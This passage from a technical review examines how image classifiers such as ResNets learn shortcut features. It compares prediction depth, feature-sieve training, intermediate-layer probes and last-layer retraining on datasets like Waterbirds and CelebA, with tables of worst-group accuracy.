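1. Record the activations of the training images after each of a series of layers, starting with the raw input and ending with the softmax output.
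2. For a given image, find the 30 training images with the most similar activations at each layer and let their labels vote.
3. Take the earliest layer from which this vote and every later one agree with the network's final answer.

If the votes after layers 0 to 5 are landbird, waterbird, landbird, waterbird, waterbird and waterbird, and the network predicts "waterbird", the prediction depth is 3. The waterbird vote after layer 1 doesn't count because the vote after layer 2 is landbird.

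Across three network architectures and four image datasets, Baldock and colleagues found that predictions with a low depth, meaning those that settled in early layers, were more often correct and varied less when they retrained the network. The network also tended to learn the images behind these predictions earlier in training. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, prediction depth had a correlation of −0.70 with the gap between the two largest logits, so predictions that settled in earlier layers also tended to be more confident.

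Prediction depth compares each layer's prediction with the network's own answer, so it needs no correct label for the image being tested. If a network mistakes a waterbird on land for a landbird because of the trees, the prediction depth can still be low. A low depth thus suggests that the image was easy for the network to classify, which might be because of a shortcut or because the bird is clearly visible.

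Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, used the measure to look for shortcuts. They call a shortcut harmful to a model if breaking its link with the label would make the training task harder for that model, and benign otherwise. To test this, they made images in which the lower half was the core feature and the upper half was a shortcut that always matched the label. They trained ResNet-18s on these images and then blanked out the shortcut. The numbers in brackets give the average prediction depth for each half on its own. Random guessing would score 50%.

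| Core half | Shortcut half | Accuracy with shortcut blanked out |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (3.9) | Photographs (6.8) | 99.0% |
| Clothing (3.9) | Handwritten digits (2.2) | 50.8% |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | Photographs (6.8) | 98.3% |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | Handwritten digits (2.2) | 50.5% |
| Handwritten digits (2.2) | Photographs (6.8) | 99.5% |
| Handwritten digits (2.2) | Japanese characters with a white patch (1.1) | 68.8% |

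The networks used shortcuts that were easier than the core feature and ignored those that were harder. The result in the last row is less clear because its standard deviation across four runs was 20 percentage points. In all six cases, accuracy on new images that still had the shortcut was about 99% or higher, so ordinary validation would not have revealed the problem.

This result provides one of the better arguments for the view. Early layers may well fail to reveal a complicated shortcut, but a network that prefers simple features would not rely on that shortcut anyway. However, whether a shortcut is easy depends on the model. Murali and colleagues describe a task in which a white patch sits in one corner for even digits and in another for odd ones. A fully connected network can use the white patch's location, but a network that combines image patches without regard to position can't.

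Their most realistic tests used chest X-rays and DenseNet-121, a network with 121 layers. For two datasets, they took most or all of the diseased and healthy images from different collections, so that traces of the source predicted the diagnosis. In both datasets, a large share of the predictions settled in layers 1 to 4. This is suspicious because pneumonia and Covid-19 are hard even for people to recognise. Heatmaps of the regions used by layer 4 highlighted areas outside the lungs.

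The third dataset, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), had a naturally occurring shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on the X-ray, so the drain predicts the diagnosis. Murali and colleagues compared patients with and without a drain, using the same healthy people as a reference. The AUC in the table measures how well the network ranks patients above healthy people (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing).

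| Patients with a collapsed lung | AUC | Mean prediction depth |
|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 53.4 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.74 | 75.3 |

After the first epoch, the predictions clustered at layers 4, 40 and 88. The clusters at layers 4 and 40 hardly changed afterwards, while the one at layer 88 grew as the network learned the harder images. Heatmaps for the early layers highlighted drains and other irrelevant objects. The early cluster was visible within two epochs in all the datasets that Murali and colleagues tested.

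People who need a drain may have a more obvious collapse, which alone could make their X-rays easier to classify, so the comparison of patients is not a clean experiment. The heatmaps suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. A mean depth of 53 out of 121 layers is also not especially early. The real shortcut was much harder to see in the distribution of depths than the differences between image sources, which the network detected in its first four layers.

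### The feature sieve

If early layers contain the shortcut, erasing the features in those layers that predict the label should force the network to learn others. *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (Tiwari and Shenoy, 2023) introduces SIFER, a training method based on this idea. It alternates between two steps.

In the identifying step, the main network trains as usual. A small auxiliary network learns to predict the label from the output of an intermediate layer, but its errors are not used to update the main network.

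In the erasing step, Tiwari and Shenoy freeze the auxiliary network and adjust only the main network's layers below it, so as to make the auxiliary prediction uninformative. The "forgetting loss" is the cross-entropy between that prediction and equal probabilities for all n classes:

forgetting loss = −(1/n) × sum over classes c of log(auxiliary probability of c)

With two classes, a confident prediction of 0.95 and 0.05 gives a loss of 1.52. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.69 when both probabilities are 0.5. Because the auxiliary network is frozen, its weights can't change to lower the loss, so the layers below have to stop supplying the feature. The two steps keep alternating because the auxiliary network may learn to use another feature when it trains again.

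Users of the method don't have to describe the shortcut, but they do have to choose several settings. The position and size of the auxiliary network determine how complex the erased features can be, and other settings control how often and how strongly the method erases them. Tiwari and Shenoy chose these settings by accuracy on validation data and included the option of erasing nothing.

They tested it on the digit and vehicle pairs that Shah and colleagues used. In an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, probes could decode the vehicle to some extent from the earlier layers, but less well from later ones, where the digit dominated. With the sieve, the digit became harder to decode from the earlier layers and the vehicle easier from later ones. On CelebA, ordinary training made gender easier to decode than hair colour, and the sieve reversed this.

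To check which half of the pictures the network used, they also randomised one half at test time. With random vehicles, the sieved network's accuracy was 48.9%, so it had stopped using the digit. But with random digits it reached only 62.4%, compared with 58.1% for ordinary training. The vehicles alone are enough for about 95%, so the network had lost the shortcut without learning to make much use of the vehicles. The sieve did much better on red 0s and green 1s, where it raised accuracy with random colours from 57.0% to 99.5%.

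For more natural images, Tiwari and Shenoy used ResNet-18s pretrained on ImageNet. The last column gives the best competing result they list.

| Test | Ordinary training | Feature sieve | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAR, settings chosen on training-like images | 35.3% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| BAR, settings chosen on test-like images | 51.9% | 72.1% | 69.9% |
| CelebA, average over groups | 70.3% | 89.0% | 91.2% |
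| CelebA, images that contradict the shortcut | 52.5% | 88.0% | 87.5% |
| NICO | 75.9% | 86.2% | 88.7% |
| ImageNet-9 | 90.8% | 97.8% | 95.7% |
| ImageNet-A | 24.9% | 40.0% | 36.0% |

The task in BAR is to classify images by which of six human activities they show, and the usual background changes at test time, for instance from rock to ice for climbing. NICO shows animals in unfamiliar settings. In ImageNet-9, objects correlate with textures, and ImageNet-A consists of photographs that ImageNet classifiers misclassify. The two competing methods that beat the sieve had advantages it lacked. The one on CelebA used labels for the shortcut, and the one on NICO searched for a better network architecture.

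The result in BAR's first row is the most impressive, because the training set contains no image that contradicts the shortcut. Methods that find minority images and repeat them therefore have nothing to repeat. The sieve can still erase the background, and it gained 30 percentage points over ordinary training without any validation images that broke the correlation.

These gains show that interfering with early label predictions can make a network more robust, but not that everything erased was a shortcut. Tiwari and Shenoy warn that simple, spurious and early-layer features are not the same thing, and that a simple feature may be the best one on some datasets, so they choose settings by validation accuracy. But if the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data, that accuracy isn't a reliable guide to which feature the sieve should keep.

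### Hard, rare and mislabelled images

The main objection to this approach is that early layers also fail on images unrelated to any shortcut. Baldock and colleagues trained 250 ResNet-18s on different parts of CIFAR-10, so each image was in the training data for some networks and new to others. They compared each image's prediction depth in these two cases and identified four extreme types, which they illustrated with pictures of birds.

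| Type | Depth as a new image | Depth as a training image | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Low | Low | Small garden birds |
| Looks like a different class | Low | High | Birds flying against a blue background, mislabelled images |
| Ambiguous unless the label is given | High | Low | Ostriches |
| Ambiguous | High | High | Unclear photographs, rare kinds of bird |

The confidence margin can partly address this. Baldock and colleagues found that early layers have low confidence on ambiguous images, so weighting images by margin would give little weight to a blurred photograph or an unusual species.

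An early readout can't distinguish a wrong label from a shortcut. If someone has labelled a duck on a lake "landbird", the readout will confidently predict "waterbird", and this will count as a confident error. A correctly labelled landbird on water produces the same result. Baldock and colleagues group mislabelled images with images of birds against a blue sky, which networks take for aeroplanes, although the sky may well be acting as a shortcut there. Wrong labels probably do less damage in distillation, because Tiwari and colleagues apply their weights to the loss for matching the teacher, and a good teacher won't necessarily repeat the wrong label.

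Errors concentrated in one group do not prove a shortcut either. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the preference for simplicity can harm a group even in balanced data with no obvious shortcut, because that group is more complex for the model. Murali and colleagues treat an early cluster of predictions as a reason for suspicion, especially if the task is difficult. They then use heatmaps to find out what the layer responds to, and leave the final judgement to people. This makes false alarms less harmful, but it works only if a person can recognise the shortcut in a heatmap.

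Ostriches and similar images raise a different difficulty, because earlier layers classified them better than the whole network did. For the 100 new images closest to this type, the full ResNet-18 was right 25% of the time, while a nearest-neighbour vote at a middle layer (layer 4 in Baldock and colleagues' numbering) was right 98% of the time. Baldock and colleagues selected these images partly because their class was easy to recognise in early layers when the network had trained on them, so the 98% is weak evidence about images in general. Still, when an intermediate layer disagrees with the output, the intermediate layer can be right.

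## The view that intermediate layers depend less on the shortcut

If an intermediate layer can yield the right class where the network's output is wrong, a classifier on that layer alone might do better than the whole network. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, tested this on networks trained and published by other researchers. (Out-of-distribution, or OOD, data differ systematically from the training data, for instance in how often waterbirds appear on land.) They found that classifiers on intermediate layers often had higher worst-group accuracy (WGA) than classifiers on the penultimate layer.

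This is surprising because Tiwari and colleagues found that probes on early layers misclassified nearly all minority images. However, they probed networks after a single pass through the data, while Uselis and Oh used fully trained ones.

### One classifier per layer

Uselis and Oh freeze the network and fit a linear probe to each layer. Alain and Bengio used such probes to examine a network, but Uselis and Oh use a probe as the classifier, so they can drop the layers after it. They train probes with several learning rates and penalties on large weights, pick the layer and settings that score best on out-of-distribution (OOD) validation images, and then measure accuracy on test images.

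They do this in two settings, which differ in the data that train the probe. In the *zero-shot* setting, the probe learns from the network's own training set, shortcut included. This makes it an ordinary probe. In the *few-shot* setting, it learns from OOD images. For Waterbirds and CelebA, these are held-out images with equal numbers from each group, so the shortcut no longer predicts the label, and the result is a balanced probe. (Fitting a balanced probe to the penultimate layer is known as last-layer retraining.)

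The table gives WGA in both settings. The networks are ResNet-50s for Waterbirds and CelebA, and ResNet-18s for MultiCelebA, a version of CelebA with several shortcuts.

| Dataset | Original network | Ordinary probe, penultimate layer | Ordinary probe, best intermediate layer | Balanced probe, penultimate layer | Balanced probe, best intermediate layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 79.4% | 87.1% | 92.9% | 93.0% |
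| CelebA | 46.9% | 56.0% | 82.0% | 88.6% | 89.7% |
| MultiCelebA | – | 20.8% | 46.0% | 76.4% | 79.6% |

Moving to an intermediate layer added 7.7 points on Waterbirds and about 25 on the other two datasets with ordinary probes, but only between 0.1 and 3.2 points with balanced probes. The penultimate layer of the Waterbirds network therefore contains nearly all the information needed to recognise the birds, but a probe trained on the original data uses it poorly. Intermediate layers help in the zero-shot setting because training on the same biased data produces a less biased classifier there.

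Uselis and Oh also estimated an upper limit for the few-shot setting by using the test images to choose the layer. On Waterbirds the result was again nearly a tie, with 93.9% for the penultimate layer and 94.0% for the layer before it. On MultiCelebA the gain was 6.3 points, about twice the gain in the table, so some of it probably comes from choosing the layer on the test images.

Part of the zero-shot improvement comes from refitting the classifier, not from using intermediate layers. Refitting the penultimate layer's classifier on the same training data raised WGA from 74.9% to 79.4% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 56.0% on CelebA. Uselis and Oh don't explain this gain. It probably arises in part because they chose the learning rate and penalty on OOD images, which favours settings that suit the minority groups.

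Even so, the zero-shot results are good for a method that leaves the network unchanged. They are slightly better than those of Just Train Twice (JTT), which has to train a second network. Correct-N-Contrast, a more elaborate method, reached 88.5% on Waterbirds and 88.8% on CelebA, but it also has to train a specialised network.

Intermediate layers helped more when balanced images were scarce. With at most 3% of them available for training the probe, the gain over the penultimate layer was 5.7 points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CelebA and 27.0 on MultiCelebA.

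Gains were smaller for vision transformers, which split an image into patches and pass them through a series of similar blocks. These few-shot comparisons used Colored MNIST, where the colour of a handwritten digit predicts the training label better than its shape, and two sets of small photographs degraded by noise, blur or other damage.

| Dataset | Gain for ResNet | Gain for vision transformer |
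|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 16.8 points | 1.1 points |
| CIFAR-10C (damaged photographs, 10 classes) | 6.3 points | 1.3 points |
| CIFAR-100C (damaged photographs, 100 classes) | 1.6 points | −0.2 points |

In the zero-shot setting, the gains were also small when the style of the pictures changed. They averaged about 2 points on silhouettes and on pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, and less than 1 point on two harder variants of ImageNet. Uselis and Oh used the test images to choose the layer for the ImageNet tests, so those results may overstate the gain.

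### Which layers did best

Uselis and Oh count eight layers in a ResNet, whether it is a ResNet-18 or a ResNet-50. Their list of components and the output sizes they report suggest that layers 4 to 7 are the ends of stages 1 to 4, and that layer 8 is the average taken after stage 4. On this reading, the best layers were in very different places:

- On Waterbirds, layer 7 of 8 reached 86.7% in the zero-shot setting. This is the end of stage 4, after 49 of the ResNet-50's 50 layers.
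- On CelebA, layer 5 of 8 reached 80.6% in the zero-shot setting. This is the end of stage 2, after 22 of 50 layers.
- On MultiCelebA, layer 6 of 8 reached 79.5% in the few-shot setting. This is the end of stage 3, after 13 of the ResNet-18's 18 layers.

The Waterbirds result is therefore little evidence about the effect of depth. Layers 7 and 8 differ only in the averaging, so a probe on layer 8 receives 2,048 numbers, while a probe on layer 7 receives 49 × 2,048 = 100,352 because Uselis and Oh do not pool the maps before probing.

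A linear probe on layer 7 can copy any linear probe on layer 8. If the layer 8 probe gives an average the weight w, the layer 7 probe can get the same result by giving each of the 49 averaged positions the weight w/49. This makes it less surprising that layer 7 did better than layer 8 on every dataset in the comparison of depths, although a probe trained on biased data is not guaranteed to do better. On Waterbirds, the layer 7 probe may have learned to give more weight to the middle of the picture, where the bird usually is, than to the scenery around it.

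CelebA provides better evidence that earlier features are less biased, since its best layer comes 27 layers before the end of stage 4. But the probe on that layer also had far more inputs than the one on the penultimate layer. Uselis and Oh checked whether the number of inputs mattered by compressing each layer's output to 512 numbers in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10C. Layer 6 still reached 74.6%, compared with 69.9% for the penultimate layer, so input size does not explain the advantage on damaged photographs. They report no such check for CelebA or Waterbirds.

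### The sensitivity score

To explain their results, Uselis and Oh propose that intermediate layers react less to a change in the data. They test this with a sensitivity score, which they compute separately for each group and layer:

sensitivity = |1 − D(training, test) ÷ D(training, training)|

D is the average squared distance between the activations of two sets of images, taken over all pairs. The score is zero if test images are as far from the training images as the training images are from each other.

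Suppose a layer outputs a single number, and the group "waterbird on land" has two training images and two test images. The table shows the score for three cases.

| Training images | Test images | D(training, test) | D(training, training) | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 0 and 2 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

In the second case, the test images have moved away from the training images, and the score rises as intended. In the third, both sets have the same centre, yet the score is three times as high because the training images lie closer together. This follows from the formula. If m is a set's mean activation and v is its average squared distance from that mean, then

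sensitivity = |(m_test − m_training)² + v_test − v_training| ÷ (2 × v_training)

For a layer with many outputs, the first term is the squared distance between the two means. Anything that shrinks v_training can raise the score, and memorisation probably shrinks it. A network that has memorised the 56 training waterbirds on land may give them nearly the same activations in its late layers, while the activations for new waterbirds on land remain scattered. The network of Sagawa and colleagues is consistent with this, since it classified all 56 correctly but often misclassified new ones.

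On CelebA and MultiCelebA, the minority groups had higher scores than the majority groups, particularly in deeper layers. The minority groups' scores were also much lower in intermediate layers than in the penultimate one. Memorising minority images would produce this pattern, and Uselis and Oh suggest memorisation as a possible reason for the penultimate layer's poor results.

However, the score cannot show that the penultimate layer contains more information about the shortcut. All the images in a group have the same shortcut value, so the score compares one set of waterbirds on land with another. A more direct test would put the same bird on water and on land and measure how much the activations change at each layer.

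Uselis and Oh's second measure has the same limitation. It uses histograms with 40 bins to compare the distribution of each output value separately between training and validation images of one group. It again shows larger differences for minority groups in the last layer. For MultiCelebA, however, they had only 40 images per group to fill the 40 bins, so two random samples from the same source would look quite different. On the damaged photographs, where sample size is not a problem, layers with larger differences did have lower accuracy.

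### Why late layers may lose useful features

One proposed cause is *neural collapse*. As training continues, a network tends to give all images of a class nearly the same activations in its last layers and to space the classes evenly apart. Uselis and Oh measure how far this has gone for two classes with

V = (variance of class 1 + variance of class 2) ÷ (2 × squared distance between the class means)

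If both variances are 4 and the squared distance is 16, V is 8 ÷ 32 = 0.25. If a later layer reduces the variances to 1 and leaves the means in place, V falls to 0.06. Full collapse would bring V to zero, and a probe on that layer could then recover almost nothing except the class the network had assigned.

In ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collapse was strongest in the penultimate layer, even on damaged test photographs. A nonlinear probe hardly improved on a linear one there (70.95% against 70.26% on the damaged CIFAR-10 images), so the missing information was probably not just encoded nonlinearly. But collapse cannot have gone nearly as far in the Waterbirds network, because a balanced probe on its penultimate layer reached 92.9%, which would be impossible if that layer had kept only the network's own biased answers.

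Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, describe a related loss that begins earlier in the network. They divide a network into an *extractor*, whose layers make the classes linearly separable, and a *tunnel*, whose layers mostly compress the extractor's output. They start the tunnel at the first layer where a linear probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy.

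| Network | Training data | Start of the tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Layer 7 of 19 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Layer 8 of 19 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | Layer 20 of 34 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | Layer 29 of 34 |

One measure of the compression is the number of directions in which a layer's activations vary appreciably. Within the tunnel of a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, this number fell to roughly the number of classes. The fall began within the first 75 training steps and lasted until the end of training.

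They then took networks trained only on CIFAR-10 and trained new probes on their layers to recognise ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most cases, accuracy was highest at the last layer before the tunnel and dropped inside it. Networks trained on fewer classes also had longer tunnels. Waterbirds and CelebA have only two classes, so networks trained on them might have long tunnels.

Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, found that the effect depends heavily on the training conditions. They trained 64 networks and measured how much accuracy on new datasets survived to the end:

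accuracy retained = 100 × (probe accuracy at the penultimate layer ÷ probe accuracy at the best layer)

Harun and colleagues call a tunnel strong when the penultimate layer retains less than 80% of the best layer's accuracy. For example, a network whose best layer reaches 80% accuracy and whose penultimate layer reaches 60% retains 75%, so it has a strong tunnel. By this standard, 39 of the 64 networks had strong tunnels, and 4 had practically none.

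Training on more classes had the greatest influence on retention. Random cropping and flipping of the training images also helped, raising average retention from 64% to 78%. Higher image resolution helped too, and Masarczyk and colleagues had used only 32 × 32 pixel images. Extra depth reduced retention, from 89% in an 11-layer VGG variant to 69% in a 17-layer one. Harun and colleagues also examined eight widely used networks pretrained on ImageNet and found no tunnel in six of them and weak tunnels in the other two, both ResNet-50s.

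These findings imply that Waterbirds' two classes should lengthen the tunnel, while its larger images should shorten it. Harun and colleagues list biased datasets among those on which nobody had yet studied the effect.

The argument also has a gap, because OOD data in both studies meant new datasets, usually with new classes. The tunnel hurt performance on them by discarding details that the old classes did not require. Water helps predict the Waterbirds labels, so compression should not be expected to discard it. The tunnel could still favour the shortcut indirectly, since a network that can fit most training images using the water may discard information about the bird's shape instead.

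### Does the best layer depend on the network or the data?

Two studies from 2024 tested which layer best separates classes that a network has never seen. Gerritz, Dyballa and Zucker (2024), in *Zero-shot generalization across architectures for visual classification*, fine-tuned seven pretrained networks to tell 15 Chinese calligraphers apart, then measured how well each layer's activations grouped the work of five other calligraphers. An intermediate layer grouped the new work best in four of the networks, including ResNet-50 and the standard vision transformer. Networks that classified the original 15 calligraphers accurately did not always group the new five well.

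Dyballa, Gerritz and Zucker (2024), in *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization*, extended the work with linear probes and found that no single depth was best for all networks. The standard vision transformer separated new classes best in its early layers, while another transformer, Swin, separated them best at its last stage. Within any one network, however, the best layer for calligraphy was usually also the best for photographs of flowers. They conclude that the pattern comes from the architecture.

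Uselis and Oh found otherwise on this last point. Their best layer differed between Waterbirds and CelebA, though they used ResNet-50s for both, and often between CIFAR-10C and CIFAR-100C for the same kind of image damage. Separating new classes is a different task from ignoring a shortcut among old ones, so a layer that works well for one need not work well for the other, even in the same architecture.

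### Tests from 2026

Later work confirms part of the claim for vision transformers. Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by layer, module by module*, probed an 86-million-parameter transformer on 11 image datasets. The last layers did worse than intermediate ones on datasets that seemed far from the pretraining images. After further training on the dataset being tested, the best layer was again at the end. But they had no direct measure of distance and ranked the datasets by the further-trained network's accuracy, so a dataset might count as distant only because it is hard.

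Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) cover 15 vision models and 18 datasets in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*. In a more controlled test, they trained probes on undamaged CIFAR-10 images and tested them on increasingly damaged ones. As the damage increased, the best-performing probes came from earlier in the network. The test closely resembles the zero-shot setting, and its result supports Uselis and Oh.

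Across all their model and dataset pairs, though, the best place to probe was most often in the final layer, usually after the activation function in the feedforward part of its block rather than at the block's output, where researchers normally probe. Always probing after that activation function in the final layer recovered 42% of the gain from the best choice of layer and position. Picking the best layer for each pair but probing at block outputs recovered only 32%. They used test accuracy to identify the best choices, so both percentages are shares of a gain that nobody could achieve in practice.

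Neither transformer study reports WGA or uses Waterbirds or CelebA. The closest recent test on planted shortcuts, *SpurAudio* (2026), compares the accuracy of audio classifiers on recordings with familiar and unfamiliar pairings of sound and background. In a 12-layer ResNet that saw one example per class, the gap between the two was at most 3.2 points at the intermediate layers and about 10 points at the final one. The gap was already present at the first stage, so early layers did encode the background.

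*SpurAudio* attributes the smaller gaps to intermediate layers being worse at telling the classes apart in general. This is a valid concern for any comparison based on gaps, because a classifier that guesses at random has no gap. But it cannot explain the CelebA result, where the intermediate layer was 26 points more accurate on the worst group.

### Choosing the layer without knowing the shortcut

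The most serious practical objection is that the method needs OOD data even in the zero-shot setting. The probe never trains on this data, but Uselis and Oh use it to select the layer, the learning rate and the penalty. For Waterbirds and CelebA, measuring WGA on validation images requires group labels, so someone must already know the shortcut.

Accuracy on ordinary validation images, which resemble the training set, generally rises with depth and peaks at or near the penultimate layer. Choosing a layer by that accuracy would therefore usually select the penultimate layer and lose the benefit of using an intermediate one.

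Uselis and Oh reply that using some OOD images for such choices is common practice. JTT depends on them too, so the comparison with it is reasonably fair. Using the labelled images only for selection is harder to justify. Training a balanced probe on the penultimate layer with the same held-out sets gives 92.9% on Waterbirds, 88.6% on CelebA and 76.4% on MultiCelebA, while using them only to select an intermediate layer gives 87.1%, 82.0% and 46.0%. Anyone with enough labelled images to balance the groups would do better to train on them, and could still gain a little by training the probe on an intermediate layer.

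A fixed rule would remove the need to select a layer. In a ResNet, the obvious candidate is the output of stage 4 before averaging, which did better than the penultimate layer on all the datasets that Uselis and Oh compared by depth. On Waterbirds, it reached 86.7%, close to the full 87.1%. The learning rate and penalty would still have to be chosen, and the rule would exclude the much earlier layer that did so well on CelebA.

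## The view that the last layer already holds enough

*Deep feature reweighting* (DFR) is a form of last-layer retraining that trains a new classifier on balanced images. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) introduced it in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* after finding that networks with poor worst-group accuracy (WGA) had often still learned the core feature. They argue that the penultimate layer encodes both the bird and the background, and that the network errs because its final classifier gives the background too much weight.

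### Evidence that the core feature survives

Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s on three versions of Waterbirds, then tested each network on ordinary test images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images whose background matches the bird | WGA, ordinary test images | Accuracy on the worse class, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
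| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The last network had never seen a waterbird on land, yet it recognised birds on grey about as well as the others did.

The logits help to explain this. The logit for a whole picture was close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone. If a duck adds 2 to the waterbird logit and a forest subtracts 3, the sum is −1 and the network classifies the picture as a landbird. If a new classifier cut the forest's contribution to a fifth, the sum would be 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 and the picture would be correctly classified as a waterbird.

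Kirichenko and colleagues also tested a small ResNet-20, without pretraining, on the two-part images of Shah and colleagues. The upper half showed the shortcut, a handwritten 0 or 1. The lower half showed the core feature, which was another digit, a piece of clothing or a vehicle, depending on the version. When the upper digit always matched the label, worst-group accuracy was 0% in all three versions, but a balanced probe on the penultimate layer still recovered the lower digits and the clothing with high accuracy. It did not do so for the vehicles.

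A control experiment weakens the clothing result. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on the upper digits alone, then fitted the same kind of probe to its response to the full pictures. The probe reached 92.5% for the lower digits, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for vehicles. The network trained on full pictures did clearly better only for the lower digits (99%). Features that separate a 0 from a 1 apparently also separate a coat from a dress, so the probe's success with clothing doesn't show that the network trained on full pictures had learned anything about clothes. When the shortcut matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, the networks trained on full pictures beat the control in all three versions.

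### How deep feature reweighting works

The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a network by ERM on the ordinary training set, without group labels.
2. Discard the final classifier, freeze everything else and record the penultimate layer's output for held-out images. Rescale each output value to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. Build a balanced set by keeping every image from the smallest group and drawing the same number at random from each of the others.
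4. Fit a new linear classifier to the balanced set.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random draws and average the weights.

Step 4 minimises

average cross-entropy + α × sum of the absolute values of the weights

The second term sets many weights to exactly zero. This matters because a ResNet-50 supplies 2,048 values per image, far more than the number of balanced images. Without the penalty, WGA on Waterbirds was 87.7% instead of 92.9%. Kirichenko and colleagues choose α by fitting on half of the validation set and measuring WGA on the other half, then refit on the whole set.

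*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) reports that the smallest validation groups contain 133 images in Waterbirds and 182 in CelebA. Each fit therefore uses 4 × 133 = 532 images for Waterbirds or 4 × 182 = 728 for CelebA, although the ten draws together cover more. Labelling also takes more work than annotating only the images used, since someone has to find the 182 blond men among CelebA's 19,867 validation images.

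| Method | Waterbirds, WGA | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, WGA | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| ERM, then DFR | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |
| GroupDRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |

DFR roughly matches GroupDRO while using far fewer group labels. Average accuracy falls by about 4 points on both datasets, as expected when a classifier stops using a shortcut that works for most images.

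Retraining more of the network on the same balanced data lowered worst-group accuracy (WGA). WGA was 90.7% on Waterbirds and 83.0% on CelebA when the whole last residual block was retrained, and 35.6% and 77.8% when all layers were retrained. This is weak evidence that the lower layers didn't need retraining, because a few hundred images are too few to train millions of weights.

A better test removed the minority groups from the first stage of training, so the CelebA network learned its features without any images of blond men. The networks had a WGA of 31.9% on Waterbirds and 21.7% on CelebA. Refitting the final classifier on a balanced subset of the training set, with the withheld images included, raised these figures to 89.9% and 89.0%.

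When Kirichenko and colleagues reused minority images from the first stage of training to refit the last layer, worst-group accuracy on CelebA reached only 80.7%. The network had probably memorised some of those images, so their activations did not reliably resemble those for new images of blond men. The balanced images should therefore be ones the network was not trained on.

### Architecture and pretraining

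If the last-layer weights are the main problem, methods such as GroupDRO may work mostly by correcting them. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko et al., 2022) tested this by applying DFR to networks trained in different ways. On Waterbirds, DFR raised ERM's WGA from 68.8% to 91.1%, while GroupDRO's changed only from 90.6% to 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, no debiasing method beat ERM by more than 1 or 2 points once both had a refitted last layer.

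The choice of network made more difference. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models on each of Waterbirds and CelebA and found that models with higher average accuracy also had higher WGA after DFR. A large ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, reached 97.2% WGA on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA after ordinary training and DFR. It was pretrained on ImageNet-22k, which is much larger than the usual 1,000-class ImageNet.

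Pretraining also complicates the claim that ERM learns the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues report these results for a ResNet-50 after DFR:

| Training before DFR | Waterbirds, WGA | CelebA, WGA |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset only, from random weights | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet, then the dataset | 92.9% | 88.3% |

On Waterbirds, most of the bird features come from ImageNet pretraining. Without it, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to 53.9%, but guessing would give about 50%, so the penultimate layer probably held little usable information about the birds. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main measure of how well a method learns features. CelebA is better evidence that the penultimate layer holds enough information, since the network learned useful hair features from the biased data alone.

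### Fewer group labels

DFR needs data in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label, and building such data usually requires knowing the shortcut. LaBonte and colleagues tried to relax this requirement. They first balanced only the classes, which requires no group labels, and refit the last layer on half of the validation set.

| Data for refitting the final classifier | Waterbirds, WGA | CelebA, WGA |
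|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 88.0% | 41.9% |
| Classes balanced | 92.6% | 73.7% |
| Groups balanced (their version of DFR) | 92.4% | 87.0% |

The Waterbirds column looks better than it should because the validation set is evenly split, so balancing its classes also balances its groups. This is not true of CelebA, where balancing the classes scored 13 points lower than balancing the groups.

However, even a few minority examples help considerably. LaBonte and colleagues started with a balanced CelebA set of 92 images per group and replaced most of the blond men with blond women. Averaged over two image and two text datasets, keeping a quarter of the original worst-group examples gave 67% of the gain over ERM.

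Their second method, SELF, looks for such images automatically. It compares the finished network with a copy saved early in training and picks the held-out images on which the two networks' predicted probabilities differ most. People then label the class of these images, as few as 20, and SELF adjusts the last layer on them. SELF's WGA was 93.0% on Waterbirds and 83.9% on CelebA. LaBonte and colleagues still used group labels to choose the settings, though they report that SELF still performs well with 1% of those labels.

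They also reported that training on 95% of the data and refitting the final classifier on the other 5%, with classes balanced in both stages, raised WGA by up to 17 points over training on all the data. They called this a free lunch. The gain was puzzling because both parts had the same rare groups.

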